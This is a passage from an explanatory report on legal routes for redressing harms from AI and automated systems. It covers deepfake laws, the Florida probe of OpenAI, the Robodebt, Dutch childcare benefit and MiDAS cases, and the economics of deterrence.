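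The low maximum sentence limits what a conviction could achieve. US extradition treaties usually cover only offences that both countries punish with more than a year in prison, so the United States would probably not have to extradite anyone. Executives might still avoid travelling to Europe, which would inconvenience them but would not remove anyone's facial data from the database.

### The Florida investigation of OpenAI

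Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026 over a shooting that killed two people at Florida State University a year earlier. Prosecutors had read the accused gunman's conversations with ChatGPT. "If ChatGPT were a person, it would be facing charges for murder," Uthmeier said in his office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026).

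ChatGPT is not a person, so prosecutors need another defendant. Florida punishes anyone who aids or counsels a crime as if they had committed it, but the helper normally has to intend that the crime take place. Someone who sold the gunman a map of the campus would not be guilty unless they knew what it was for and wanted to help. The investigators asked OpenAI for records that could help identify a defendant and show intent, including its policies on users who threaten others and on reporting crimes to the police, organisation charts from three dates, and a list of everyone who worked on ChatGPT.

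Such records might show that a named employee had seen warning signs and ignored a rule about reporting them. Even then, failing to report someone is very different from intending murder, and prosecutors would more plausibly look for a lesser offence. OpenAI replied that the chatbot is not responsible for the crime, according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

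Florida sued OpenAI in civil court on 1 June. Criminal charges were still only a possibility in late September, when Attorney General Uthmeier asked the court to restrict the company's development work (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*). No chatbot maker is known to have faced criminal charges over what its chatbot told a user.

### What victims get

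A prison sentence can bring a victim safety and some satisfaction, but it does not pay for therapy or lost work. Most countries also let criminal courts award victims money. In England, the court must consider ordering the offender to pay compensation, but takes account of what the offender can afford. The Take It Down Act requires judges to order restitution for the victim's full losses, such as treatment, lost income and lawyers' fees, whatever the offender's means. This restitution does not cover distress itself.

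Collecting restitution is harder. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2018 that federal offenders owed $110 billion in restitution, and that prosecutors considered $100 billion of it uncollectible because the offenders could not pay. Strahler's victims may also struggle to collect what he owes them, because he will be in prison for years.

France is more generous to victims. They can join a prosecution as a civil party, which lets their lawyers read the investigating judge's file, ask for further inquiries and claim damages in the same trial. If prosecutors refuse to act, or do nothing for three months, a victim can usually go directly to an investigating judge. People whose photos Grok altered could join the Paris case as civil parties, and police would have collected the company's internal evidence for them. If damages go unpaid, a state-backed service advances the full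 amount of awards up to €1,000 and 30% of larger awards, up to a limit of €3,000.

State funds for crime victims pay even if nobody is caught, but they mostly cover violence. The British scheme pays between £1,000 and £500,000 for injuries from violent crime and does not normally cover harm from an image made and shared online.

Deepfake victims can sue the person who made the deepfake for damages, but it is unclear whether US federal law gives them a right to do so. The Take It Down Act gives them no express right to sue, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. A 2022 law lets people sue over genuine intimate images, but courts have not settled whether it also covers fakes.

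The most useful part of the Take It Down Act may be its removal duty, which applies even if no offender is caught. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have had to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person shown, and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this. The Congressional Research Service notes that these provisions mention intimate images but not forgeries, so a platform could argue that they exclude deepfakes. It also sets out the opposite reading, which is stronger because the Act defines a forgery as a kind of intimate image. The British government proposed a similar 48-hour duty in an amendment described in JMW's *Non-consensual intimate images*.

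Seizing a website can remove far more images at once. In June 2026, after a tip from Italy, US authorities seized two sites that specialised in fakes of famous women. French police arrested a man in Nice who had allegedly helped run them.

### Offences for developers

Section 99 of Britain's Crime and Policing Act makes it an offence to provide or distribute software designed to strip the clothes from pictures of real people, according to the law firm Kingsley Napley (2026). The maximum sentence is three years in prison, and UK companies can commit the offence abroad. A companion offence covers tools made to generate child abuse images.

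The UK Parliament approved the offence of creating deepfakes in June 2025, but it applied only from 6 February 2026, under the Ministry of Justice's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* (2026). Ministers brought it into force after the Grok controversy, according to Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026).

The case for such offences is partly practical, because prosecuting a supplier could prevent thousands of images, whereas police have to find users one at a time. Strahler had more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, and all of them remained available to other people after his conviction. In July 2026 San Francisco's city attorney demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 "nudify" apps from their stores, which suggests that such apps are easy to get.

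Criminal law can also punish managers personally, which company fines do not. A company can treat a fine as a business expense, refuse to pay it from abroad, as Clearview has done, or go bankrupt, as Character Technologies did. By then, the managers responsible may have left with their money. They could still face prison, though research on punishment suggests that the chance of being caught deters people more than the length of the sentence.

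General-purpose tools are the hardest to legislate for. A law limited to software built for abuse would miss Grok, unless a prosecutor could show that its "spicy mode" was meant for undressing real people, while a law covering any software capable of abuse would include ordinary photo editors. Minnesota's 2026 ban on "nudification" technology has run into this objection, and xAI has sued to block it on free speech grounds. Masnick (2026), in *nudify*, has no sympathy for the company but agrees with it about the law, which he calls badly drafted and far too broad. He adds that a bad law lets Musk pose as a defender of the First Amendment.

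According to Cole, a US federal appeals panel held in August 2026 that people have a constitutional right to possess AI-generated child abuse images at home if no real child appears in them. Producing or distributing such images can still be a crime.

Offences based on carelessness would avoid the difficulty of proving intent, but they would also criminalise engineers for honest mistakes that looked obvious only afterwards. A developer that now publishes a report on a dangerous failure might also say nothing if its staff faced prosecution, and regulators would lose information that helps them protect other users.

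British law has a model that sits between these positions. A company commits an offence if someone acting for it pays a bribe, or if someone acting for a large company commits fraud to benefit it, unless the company had adequate or reasonable procedures to prevent it. Prosecutors do not have to prove what the directors knew. These offences do not cover a chatbot's actions, because a person must have committed the bribery or fraud. Parliament could create a similar offence for developers whose systems repeatedly produce a few clearly defined outputs, such as sexual images of real people, and let them defend themselves with records of their tests and safeguards. A developer that had ignored months of warnings could not defend itself by arguing that no individual meant harm.

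## Automated welfare debts: one kind of harm taken through every route

Cases over three government systems that wrongly accused benefit claimants have together gone through almost every route covered so far. Robodebt in Australia, the childcare benefit checks in the Netherlands and MiDAS in Michigan all demanded money that people did not owe. None was AI in the modern sense. Robodebt and MiDAS ran mostly on fixed rules and simple arithmetic. The Dutch tax authority used a risk model that learned from past cases, but officials decided what to reclaim.

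The comparison still helps because the victims, much like people whom a newer system rejects or accuses, received a decision with little explanation and had to disprove it themselves. These cases also began more than ten years ago, so most have reached a result, unlike the lawsuits over chatbots. But the defendant was a government. An AI company, unlike a government, can run out of money, may not have records of everyone it harmed, and cannot be voted out.

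### How income averaging invents a debt

Australian unemployment benefit depended on what a person earned each fortnight. From July 2015 the welfare department took people's annual pay from tax records, spread it evenly over the time they had worked for each employer, and compared the result with the income they had reported each fortnight. If the averaged figure was higher, they appeared to have underreported their income.

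Suppose a woman earned A$1,300 a fortnight in a shop from July to December 2012, then lost the job and claimed benefits from January to June 2013. The employer's tax record wrongly shows her working there for the whole financial year.

1. Her pay for the tax year is 13 × A$1,300 = A$16,900.
2. The system spreads this over 26 fortnights, which gives A$650 for each one, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.
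3. At the time, each dollar of income between A$62 and A$250 a fortnight reduced the benefit by 50 cents, and each dollar above that by 60 cents, as explained by Klapdor, in *Raising the allowance income free area*. An income of A$650 would therefore have reduced it by A$94 + A$240 = A$334.
4. Over the 13 fortnights on benefit, the apparent overpayment is A$4,342. A 10% recovery fee brings the debt to about A$4,776.

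She owes nothing because she had no income while claiming. Averaging could also understate a real overpayment, and it was almost never accurate. According to Austaxpolicy, benefit data analysed for the later royal commission showed that only about 5% of people with earnings on the main unemployment benefit had a stable income through the year.

Before the automated system, staff used averaging only after trying every other way to find out what a person had earned, including writing to the employer. They investigated about 20,000 cases a year. The automated system made averaging the default, left claimants to find payslips that could be six years old, and was meant to handle about 783,000 cases in 2016/17. By the end, the government had claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people without a legal basis, and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. Beach (2026),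 the judge who approved the final settlement, gives these totals in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*.

### Robodebt, route by route

| Date | Route | What it found | What it changed | What it paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From March 2017 | Tribunal decisions | Averaging could not prove a debt | Only the debt in each case | Nothing beyond cancelling that debt |
| April 2017 | Ombudsman's report | Poor letters and support, but accurate debts | Clearer letters, a helpline number, fewer automatic fees | Nothing |
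| April 2019 | Ombudsman's follow-up | "Significant progress" | Four more recommendations | Nothing |
| November 2019 | Amato test case | The debt was invalid | The government gave up averaging as sole proof | A refund and less than A$100 in interest |
| June 2021 | Class action settlement | No ruling on fault | A promise not to pursue invalid debts | A$112 million, on top of refunds |
| July 2023 | Royal commission | The scheme was neither fair nor legal | Thousands of documents became public | Nothing |
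| September 2025 | Second settlement, approved June 2026 | No ruling on fault | Bereaved relatives could claim | Up to A$475 million |
| March 2026 | Corruption inquiry | Two officials engaged in serious corrupt conduct | No new recommendations | Nothing |

The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, received 331 complaints about these debts in the five months to March 2017, according to the Parliament of Australia. The department had sent debt notices to 126,571 people under the scheme in 2016. *Centrelink's automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), the acting ombudsman's report, describes complainants much like the woman in the example. One, Ms H, had told the department that she left a job in November 2010, but the system averaged her pay over the whole year and billed her for A$5,874.53. Her debt was eventually cut to zero.

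Glenn nevertheless accepted that the debts were accurate "based on the information which is available" to the department. Where the department had no fortnightly pay records, that information was the average. He noted that the department had never estimated how many debts were too high, but he did not examine whether the law allowed averaging.

Two years later, his successor Manthorpe (2019) reported in *Centrelink's Automated Debt Raising and Recovery System* that the share of debts reduced or cancelled after people contacted the department had fallen from about 16% to 8%. The fall does not necessarily mean that the debts had become more accurate, because an unlawful debt counts as correct under this measure if nobody disputed it. Few people disputed their debts; the department had written to 114,653 people to tell them they could ask for a review, and 707 asked. Manthorpe also found that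 the department's letters still did not clearly explain averaging, although Glenn had recommended that they should.

The tribunal handled the law better but also failed to stop the scheme. Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled in March 2017 that debts raised by averaging were unlawful, as The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* recounts. Other members reached the same view in other cases. An appeal would have produced a public ruling from a higher tier, but the department did not appeal and kept sending the same demands to everyone else.

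Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, then looked for a case to take to the Federal Court. The department cancelled the first client's debt after she sued, which left little for the court to decide. The second client, Deanna Amato, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then studied on a student benefit. To defend her case, the government had to ask its most senior legal adviser whether averaging was lawful, and he advised in September 2019 that it was not. On 19 November, the department stopped relying on averaging alone. Eight days later, the court declared Amato's debt invalid, with the government's consent.

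The government gave way on the Robodebt scheme before the court found it unlawful, because it expected to lose. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* says instead that the scheme ended only after the court's finding. The order matters for other test cases.

### Two settlements and a royal commission

A class action began on the day the department changed its practice. In 2020, while the case was under way, the government agreed to refund the debts, and it paid most of the refunds late that year. The first settlement added A$112 million, including legal costs. According to Services Australia's *Robodebt class action settlement*, the payments worked like interest on the money people had repaid. The fund averaged less than A$300 for each of the 381,000 people who had paid, and they did not have to register.

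The claimants could not then prove that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. That changed after a new government set up a royal commission, a public inquiry with power to compel evidence, in August 2022. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, puts the commission's budget at about A$30 million. The commission published thousands of documents that the class action's lawyers had never seen. These showed, for example, that government lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was legal, and that the proposal Cabinet approved in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no new law was necessary.

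The commission also criticised the bodies that should have stopped the scheme, calling the ombudsman, the tribunal and the information commissioner ineffective "in presenting any hindrance to the Scheme's continuance" (preface, reproduced in Tasmanian Times' *Report*, 2023). It found that a minister, Alan Tudge, had abused his power by using information about benefit recipients in the media to discourage criticism. People who complain about a company's AI system could face the same tactic, since the company holds their conversations or applications.

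In September 2024, two members of the class action used the new documents to ask for permission to appeal against the 2021 settlement. They wanted to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which requires an official to have known that an act was unlawful and would harm people, or to have been recklessly indifferent to both. A year later, before the appeal was heard, the government agreed to a new settlement of A$475 million. This was more than four times the first settlement, although the people, debts and refunds were the same and only the evidence of what officials knew had changed.

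The terms show how hard it is to compensate 400,000 people fairly:

- People who repaid money they did not owe can take A$1,750 without proving anything further. Most others with an averaged debt can get A$1,000 if they show that it caused them a loss.
- People who suffered more can ask for an individual assessment, with up to A$50,000 for a recognised psychiatric illness. Relatives who became ill after a death to which a debt contributed can claim too.
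- People who received a letter but no averaged debt get nothing.
- Lawyers have up to A$60 million to run the scheme, on top of the compensation. Any compensation left over returns to the government.

The company that had funded the case requested a share of A$71.25 million, but Beach cut this to A$35 million, about six times what the company had spent. He accepted that probably no other funder would have taken the case, so without this one there might have been no second settlement.

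This time people had to register, and about 34% did. Beach called the rate neither impressively high nor troublingly low, and thought that many of those affected might struggle with any official process. That is well above the claim rates in most consumer class actions, but the government already knew who the victims were. The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026) reports about 125,000 registered claimants, which would mean about A$3,500 each if the whole fund were spent. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, fixed payments run from October 2026 to March 2027, and individual payments should start in mid-2028. Some people will have waited 12 years by then.

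### The corruption inquiry

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, including Scott Morrison, the minister who took the scheme to Cabinet and later became prime minister. The anti-corruption commission at first declined to investigate, as Open Forum's *Learning the lessons from “robodebt”* notes, and started only in April 2025. It found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, according to its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*. Mark Withnell intentionally misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal in 2015, and Serena Wilson intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four, including Morrison, of corruption.

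Nobody faces prosecution, because the commission decided that the admissible evidence would not prove an offence beyond reasonable doubt. Key admissions made to the inquiry cannot be used in a criminal trial. Requiring people to answer an inquiry's questions may therefore reveal what happened but leave too little admissible evidence to punish anyone.

The finding about Wilson partly excuses the ombudsman's 2017 report, because an ombudsman normally relies on the agency to answer honestly. An ombudsman would likewise rely on a developer to describe its model honestly. But Carney had reached the right answer a month earlier by reading the benefit law, which the ombudsman could also have done.

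### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents pay for childcare and the tax authority reimburses much of the cost. For years, if a parent could not prove they had paid their full share, the authority reclaimed the entire benefit for the year, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 a risk model helped choose whom to check, and one of its inputs was whether an applicant had Dutch nationality. Parents lost homes and jobs, and some families broke up.

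In August 2017 the national ombudsman reported on 232 families whose benefits the authority had stopped in a single investigation. He called the treatment disproportionately harsh and recommended compensation. Unlike his Australian counterpart, he identified the injustice. But his findings did not bind the authority, and the first of these families were not paid until the end of 2019.

For years the courts made matters worse, because the Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, ruled that the law obliged the authority to reclaim everything, so parents who appealed usually lost. In October 2019 it reversed this and held that the authority could reclaim a proportionate amount, and it later apologised. Someone harmed by an automated decision can therefore have a free hearing, a lawyer and a final ruling, and still lose because the judges have misread the rule that the system applies.

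Reporting by the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws broke the deadlock, together with persistent questions from two members of parliament and material gathered by a lawyer for the parents. A parliamentary inquiry concluded in December 2020 that parents had suffered "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned the next month.

The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for processing applicants' nationality unlawfully and in a discriminatory way. In 2022 it added €3.7 million over a secret blacklist of more than 270,000 suspected fraudsters. The fines established that the conduct was illegal, but the money stayed within the state and none of it went to parents.

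The finance ministry had itself asked prosecutors to consider whether officials had committed discrimination or extortion. In January 2021, prosecutors declined to pursue the case because the tax authority was immune from prosecution as part of the state and they saw no grounds for suspecting individual officials of a crime. Private AI developers have no such immunity, but proving what any individual intended would be difficult in their case too.

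### Paying everyone: the Dutch compensation scheme

A state compensation scheme pays victims under rules the government sets, without each of them having to sue. At the end of 2020, the Dutch government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it recognised as a victim, however small their losses, and more to those with greater losses. It also cancelled many of their debts and later added payments for their children.

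A flat payment can be made quickly, because staff only have to decide whether someone was a victim. But the generous sum attracted far more applications than the government expected. About 69,000 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, and officials have recognised more than 40,000 as victims. The expected cost rose from about €500 million to more than €7 billion by 2024. Much of the delay came from the second stage, when staff had to reconstruct each family's losses from old and incomplete files. Parents have gone to court over late decisions, and the state has had to pay penalties for missing deadlines.

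The Australian royal commission considered a scheme of this kind and advised against it as too complex. It recommended higher benefits for everyone instead, according to SBS. Welfare groups welcomed higher benefits, but one still wanted compensation. The second Robodebt settlement then introduced most features of such a scheme, with fixed payments for some people and individual assessments for others. Its fixed payments are much smaller than the Dutch one. The total is capped, so the cost is predictable, but payments could shrink if claims exceed the fund.

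### The SyRI judgment

The Dutch benefits scandal is often confused with SyRI, a separate system that combined data from several government agencies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. Civil rights groups and a trade union federation sued the state over the law that authorized it. In February 2020, the District Court of The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights, mainly because nobody outside the government could check how the system worked. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

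The groups did not have to present anyone who had lost money, and the court did not have to find that SyRI had wrongly flagged anyone. This made it possible to challenge a secret system, as in the Dutch complaint over Facebook's job adverts, but the judgment awarded no compensation.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in October 2013 to detect fraud and cut staff costs. The system could find people guilty of fraud without human involvement. It spread pay evenly over weeks, as Robodebt did over fortnights, and sent questionnaires to online accounts that many people no longer checked. It treated people who did not answer in time as fraudsters. They had to repay the benefit plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the money from their wages and tax refunds.

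In a first review, the state checked 22,427 findings made entirely by computer and found that 93% were wrong. A wider review found error rates of 85% among 40,195 automated findings and 44% among 22,589 findings in which staff had some involvement, or about 44,000 wrongful findings in total. The 44% rate is a reason for caution about relying on human review as a safeguard, although staff may have seen different kinds of case from those decided by computer alone.

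Unemployed workers and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015, and the agency stopped issuing fully automated fraud findings that August. A 2017 settlement required the agency to review past cases. The state returned about $21 million, but people who had gone bankrupt or lost their homes also wanted damages.

A second lawsuit, *Bauserman*, filed in September 2015, sought those damages. The claimants first had to defeat an argument that they had filed too late. In 2022 Michigan's Supreme Court decided that people could claim money from the state for a breach of its constitution, and the state settled for $20 million that October. Only people whose money the state had taken after early March 2015 could share in the settlement, a few thousand in all. If there were 3,000 of them and the lawyers took a third, the average payment was about $4,400.

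### What stopped each system

| System | From first harm to halt | What halted it | Who was paid | Individuals punished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Just over four years | Legal aid test case | Refunds for most who had repaid; about 34% registered for further compensation | None; corruption findings against two officials |
| Dutch childcare benefits | At least five years, and much longer for some | Court ruling, after pressure from the press and parliament | More than 40,000 parents; the full number harmed is unknown | None; the cabinet resigned |
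| MiDAS | Just under two years | The agency, four months after a lawsuit | Refunds after the review; damages for roughly 7% of wrongful findings, if 3,000 people shared them | None known |
| SyRI | More than five years after its legal basis took effect | Court ruling | Nobody | None |

Fraser and Stardust (2025) argue in *Retrofitters, pragmatists and activists* that litigation did more than anything else to expose SyRI, MiDAS and Robodebt and bring about change. They interviewed 20 Australian lawyers, academics and campaigners about such lawsuits, and those who had worked in litigation tended to be the most positive about it. Fraser and Stardust credit the class action with the A$751 million that the government agreed to repay. The government had repaid most of that money before a court approved the settlement, though the pending lawsuit probably helped push it to do so.

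Litigation brought about the change in three of the four systems, but it did much less to expose the harm. Robodebt had attracted heavy public criticism by the end of 2016 because victims had told journalists and campaigners about their debts. The publicity did not stop the scheme, which ran for three more years, but it helped lawyers find clients. In Michigan, law clinics and union lawyers spotted the pattern in their clients' cases, and the Detroit paper *Metro Times* reported on it in July 2015, a month before the agency gave way.

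Courts did not always correct the harm. In the Dutch benefits scandal, they supported the authority until 2019, and journalists and members of parliament challenged it instead. Political inquiries can come late. The Australian inquiry began after the scheme had ended and depended on a change of government, but the documents it uncovered led to a further A$475 million for people who had already settled for A$112 million.

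Nearly all the decisive lawsuits depended on funding from someone other than the victims, such as a legal aid body, a union, a campaign group or a commercial funder. Amato's refund and interest would not have paid for a day of a barrister's time. Victims of a private company's system could find the same kinds of funder, but a public inquiry would seldom obtain the company's internal documents for them. They would usually have to rely on court disclosure or a regulator willing to publish its findings.

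## Whether the routes make companies more careful

Courts and political pressure stopped the automated welfare systems only after they had accused or billed tens of thousands of people. Deterrence would have helped those people sooner, because an agency that expected to pay for its wrong debts would have had a reason to check them first. A company can estimate what a system's mistakes will cost it like this:

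> Expected liability = (people harmed × share who claim × share who win × average award) + (chance of a penalty × size of the penalty)

Suppose better testing would cost a company £1 million and prevent £3 million of harm. The testing is worthwhile for society, but it saves the company money only if the company would otherwise expect to pay more than £1 million for that harm. If the company expected to pay for all the harm, it would have a reason to take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented.

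Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968) assumes that people offend when they expect to gain more from it than from anything else they could do. To make up for offenders who escape, Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in the encyclopedia article *law, public enforcement of*, set the fine at the harm divided by the chance of having to pay. A company that pays for one harm in ten should therefore pay ten times the harm when it does. Polinsky and Shavell accept that the expected fine should be somewhat lower than the harm, because catching more offenders costs money.

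### 10,000 people who each lose £300

Suppose a bank's faulty software costs 10,000 customers £300 each, or £3 million in all. If 5% of them complain to the ombudsman and 30% of those win, the bank pays 150 people a total of £45,000 in redress. It also pays the ombudsman £680 per case, which for 500 cases comes to £338,000 after the free allowance, more than seven times the redress.

The table compares this with other ways the case could go. The chance of a fine is set at 1.3%, the average share of EU data protection cases that end in one. The fine is set at £14 million, as in the ICO's case against Capita. The class action figures are based on a one in four chance that lawyers bring a case and reach a settlement, with the bank paying £500,000 in legal costs for both sides. In the first class action, 9% of victims claim, the median rate in the US study of settlements.

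| What happens | Victims can expect | The bank can expect to pay | Share of the £3 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| The bank fights all 500 complaints at the ombudsman | £45,000 | £383,000 | 13% |
| The bank pays all 500 people before they go to the ombudsman | £150,000 | £150,000 | 5% |
| A regulator may fine the bank | Nothing | £182,000 | 6% |
| Class action in which the bank pays only valid claims | £67,500 | £192,500 | 6% |
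| Class action with a fixed fund of £1.5 million | £375,000 | £500,000 | 17% |

Settling is cheaper than paying the fees, so the bank never has to lose more than £150,000 through complaints, and the other 9,500 victims cost it nothing. Even if it also faced a fine and the more expensive class action, it could expect to pay about £832,000, less than the £1 million that testing would have cost.

A fine could close the gap only if it were very large or much more likely. With a 1.3% chance of being imposed, it would have to be about £231 million. UK data protection law caps fines at £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so only a company with a turnover of at least about £5.8 billion could receive one that large. If the regulator fined one such company in five, £15 million would be enough. The chance of a fine is probably higher than 1.3% for a bank that had harmed 10,000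 people, since many of the cases behind that figure were minor.

Wrong decisions weaken the incentive further. As Polinsky and Shavell explain, letting off a careless company lowers what it expects to pay, and penalising a careful one reduces the advantage of being careful. If an ombudsman upheld 40% of complaints against a company that never tested its software and 30% against one that tested thoroughly, testing would reduce a company's chance of losing a complaint by only 10 percentage points. AI cases are prone to such mistakes because the people deciding them often cannot examine the system.

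Another problem is that a company cannot pay more than it has. Suppose leaving out a safeguard creates a 1% chance of causing £500 million of harm. A small developer would go bankrupt long before paying that much, so raising an award above what it can pay would not make it more careful. If it were instead sure to be fined £5 million for leaving out the safeguard, the fine would equal the expected harm, and the developer might be able to pay it. The AI Act's penalties for breaking safety rules work this way, since the authorities can impose them before anyone is hurt.

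### Do lawsuits make products safer?

The formula leaves out the pressure companies face from customers who can go elsewhere and from rules they must follow anyway. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that for many widely sold products these pressures already provide most of the incentive to make products safe. Carmakers, for example, fitted electronic stability control to many cars before US regulators required it, because buyers wanted it. Lawsuits would then add little safety, yet the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

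They support this with studies from the decades when US product lawsuits multiplied:

- **Small aircraft.** The industry's liability costs rose from $24 million in 1976 to $210 million in 1986. The rate of fatal accidents had been falling for years and then fell more slowly.
- **Cars.** A statistical analysis of road deaths from 1950 to 1988 found essentially no effect of liability. Five case studies of particular defects found that manufacturers responded mainly to regulators and to the risk to their reputation, though lawsuits may have hastened some improvements.
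- **Vaccines.** Lawsuits over the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus rose from an average of two a year in 1978–80 to 217 a year in 1985–87. The vaccine stayed essentially the same.

These results only weakly support the claim that liability has no effect. Regulation, technology and driving habits changed over the same years, and there was no comparable group of manufacturers free of lawsuits. A vaccine may also stay the same because nobody has a better one, and small effects would not show up in national accident figures. Goldberg and Zipursky defended product liability in a reply, *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* (2010). They have long argued that lawsuits also give injured people a way to hold the wrongdoer to account, which accident statistics do not measure.

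A later study, *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2012), had a better comparison. A US law of 1994 ended manufacturers' liability for small aircraft once they were 18 years old, so the study could compare accidents before and after an aircraft passed that age. The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), a post by Tabarrok on the blog Marginal Revolution. The manufacturers had built these planes decades earlier and no longer controlled them, so the improvement must have come from owners and pilots, who could no longer count on compensation from the manufacturer and took more care.

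That finding applies to AI where the user can prevent the harm. A company that could pass liability for every chatbot error to the developer would have less reason to check the chatbot's answers. The finding has little bearing on a job applicant whom software rejects, because the applicant cannot make the software more accurate.

The argument that customers keep companies careful also fails when the people harmed are not customers. Polinsky and Shavell themselves consider the case for liability stronger when a company injures strangers, such as fishermen harmed by an oil spill, because strangers cannot punish it by shopping elsewhere. Angela Lipps was a stranger to the company whose software matched her face, and Mary Louis did not choose SafeRent. Employers and landlords buy screening tools, and they may notice when a tool accepts a bad applicant but seldom learn that it has rejected a good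 one. Chatbot users are customers and can leave, though many pay nothing and a distressed teenager may be the least likely to go.

### Publishing complaints

Complaints can also affect a company by informing its other customers. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, forwards complaints to banks and other financial companies. In March 2013 it began to publish mortgage complaints, including the bank's name and response. Dou and Roh (2024), in *Public Disclosure and Consumer Financial Protection*, measured the effects of publishing them.

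The study compared mortgage applications before and after complaints were published, between banks with many and few complaints, and between counties where the same bank had more or fewer complaints. This should remove the effect of a local recession or of trouble at one bank. Where a bank's complaints were higher by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, applications fell by 10.5% and the amount people asked to borrow fell by 9.1%. The fall began a year after publication. Small business lending by the same banks did not change similarly, so a general loss of trust is a less likely explanation.

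The banks also seem to have responded. A bank with unusually many complaints in one month tends to have fewer in the next, whatever it does, but the drop was larger after publication. About 37% of an unusual rise then carried over into the following month, compared with about 44% before. The change was concentrated among the banks with the most complaints. The loss of applications faded in 2016 and 2017, perhaps because banks had improved, or perhaps because borrowers were paying less attention to the complaints by then.

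The effect was stronger where people were better educated and banks competed harder. Minority applicants reacted less to serious complaints than white applicants did. Total mortgage applications did not change, so borrowers seem to have moved from one large bank to another. Dou and Roh warn that banks might have improved their mortgages at the expense of products that the database did not cover. Other research on the same release found that banks with more complaints raised their approval rates relative to local rivals, especially in states with stronger enforcement. Publicity may therefore work partly by drawing regulators' attention.

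In 2015 the CFPB started publishing complainants' own accounts, with their consent. Li (2024), in *Does the Disclosure of Consumer Complaints Reduce Racial Disparities*, finds that the banks concerned then discriminated less against minority borrowers than other lenders did. Li estimates that this saved those borrowers $102 million in interest and helped more than 14,000 minority households a year get loans. Individual borrowers, like job applicants rejected by software, can seldom detect such discrimination themselves.

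The CFPB said in August 2026 that it would stop publishing these accounts (Berry, 2026, *CFPB will no longer publish consumer complaint narratives*). It called them "a less-than-representative sample of one-sided experiences", a criticism that companies had made for years (Jacobs, 2026, *The Federal Agency That's Supposed to Protect Consumers*). The description is fair, but the complaints were still informative. Dou and Roh found that banks with more mortgage complaints faced more CFPB enforcement and larger settlements over the next five years. Their results come from before the CFPB published written accounts, so publishing only the number of complaints against each company may be enough to have some effect.

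A similar list of AI complaints would work best for products that people choose, such as chatbots. Job applicants cannot avoid an employer's screening software, though employers could use the list when deciding which software to buy. The list would also need to adjust for how many people use each product, because a chatbot with a hundred times as many users will attract more complaints even if it is safer.

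### Fines and the chance of being caught

A data protection fine can also lower a company's share price. In a study of 25 announcements of GDPR fines, mostly against listed European companies, share prices fell by about 1% on average within three days, after allowing for movements in the wider market. In almost all cases the loss in market value was far greater than the fine.

This is evidence that investors care about fines, which gives managers a reason to avoid them. It does not show that the companies handled data better afterwards, and 25 announcements is a small sample. Private developers also have no daily share price. Some of the loss may reflect the breach itself, or lawsuits that investors expected to follow.

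The balance between the likelihood of punishment and its size also matters. A 1% chance of a £10 million fine and a 50% chance of a £200,000 fine have the same expected cost. Becker noted that people with experience of the courts generally believed that changing the probability of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment, but he knew of no prominent theory that explained why. Later criminological research broadly supports this belief, though most of it concerns offences such as theft and drink-driving.

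Companies may respond similarly, since a manager may ignore a remote risk or expect to have left before any fine arrives. But large companies employ lawyers to assess remote risks, and a fine big enough to threaten the business gets the board's attention. The research on individuals therefore gives some support to frequent, moderate penalties over a few enormous ones, but it isn't strong enough to settle the question for AI developers.

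### Product changes after lawsuits

Character Technologies changed its app twice after families began to sue. On the day in October 2024 that Megan Garcia filed her lawsuit, the company announced measures to stop minors having sexual conversations with its chatbots, according to eWeek's *Character.AI to Ban Romantic AI Chats for Minors*. A year later it went further and ended open-ended chat for under-18s from 25 November 2025, limiting them to two hours a day until then. The change affected about 10% of its 20 million users, SiliconANGLE (2025) reports. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, lists the same restriction, so the change reached beyond the US, where the families had sued.

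OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in late September 2025, about a month after Adam Raine's parents sued. Parents can link their account to their teenager's, set hours when the chatbot is unavailable, and receive an alert if the system detects signs of serious distress.

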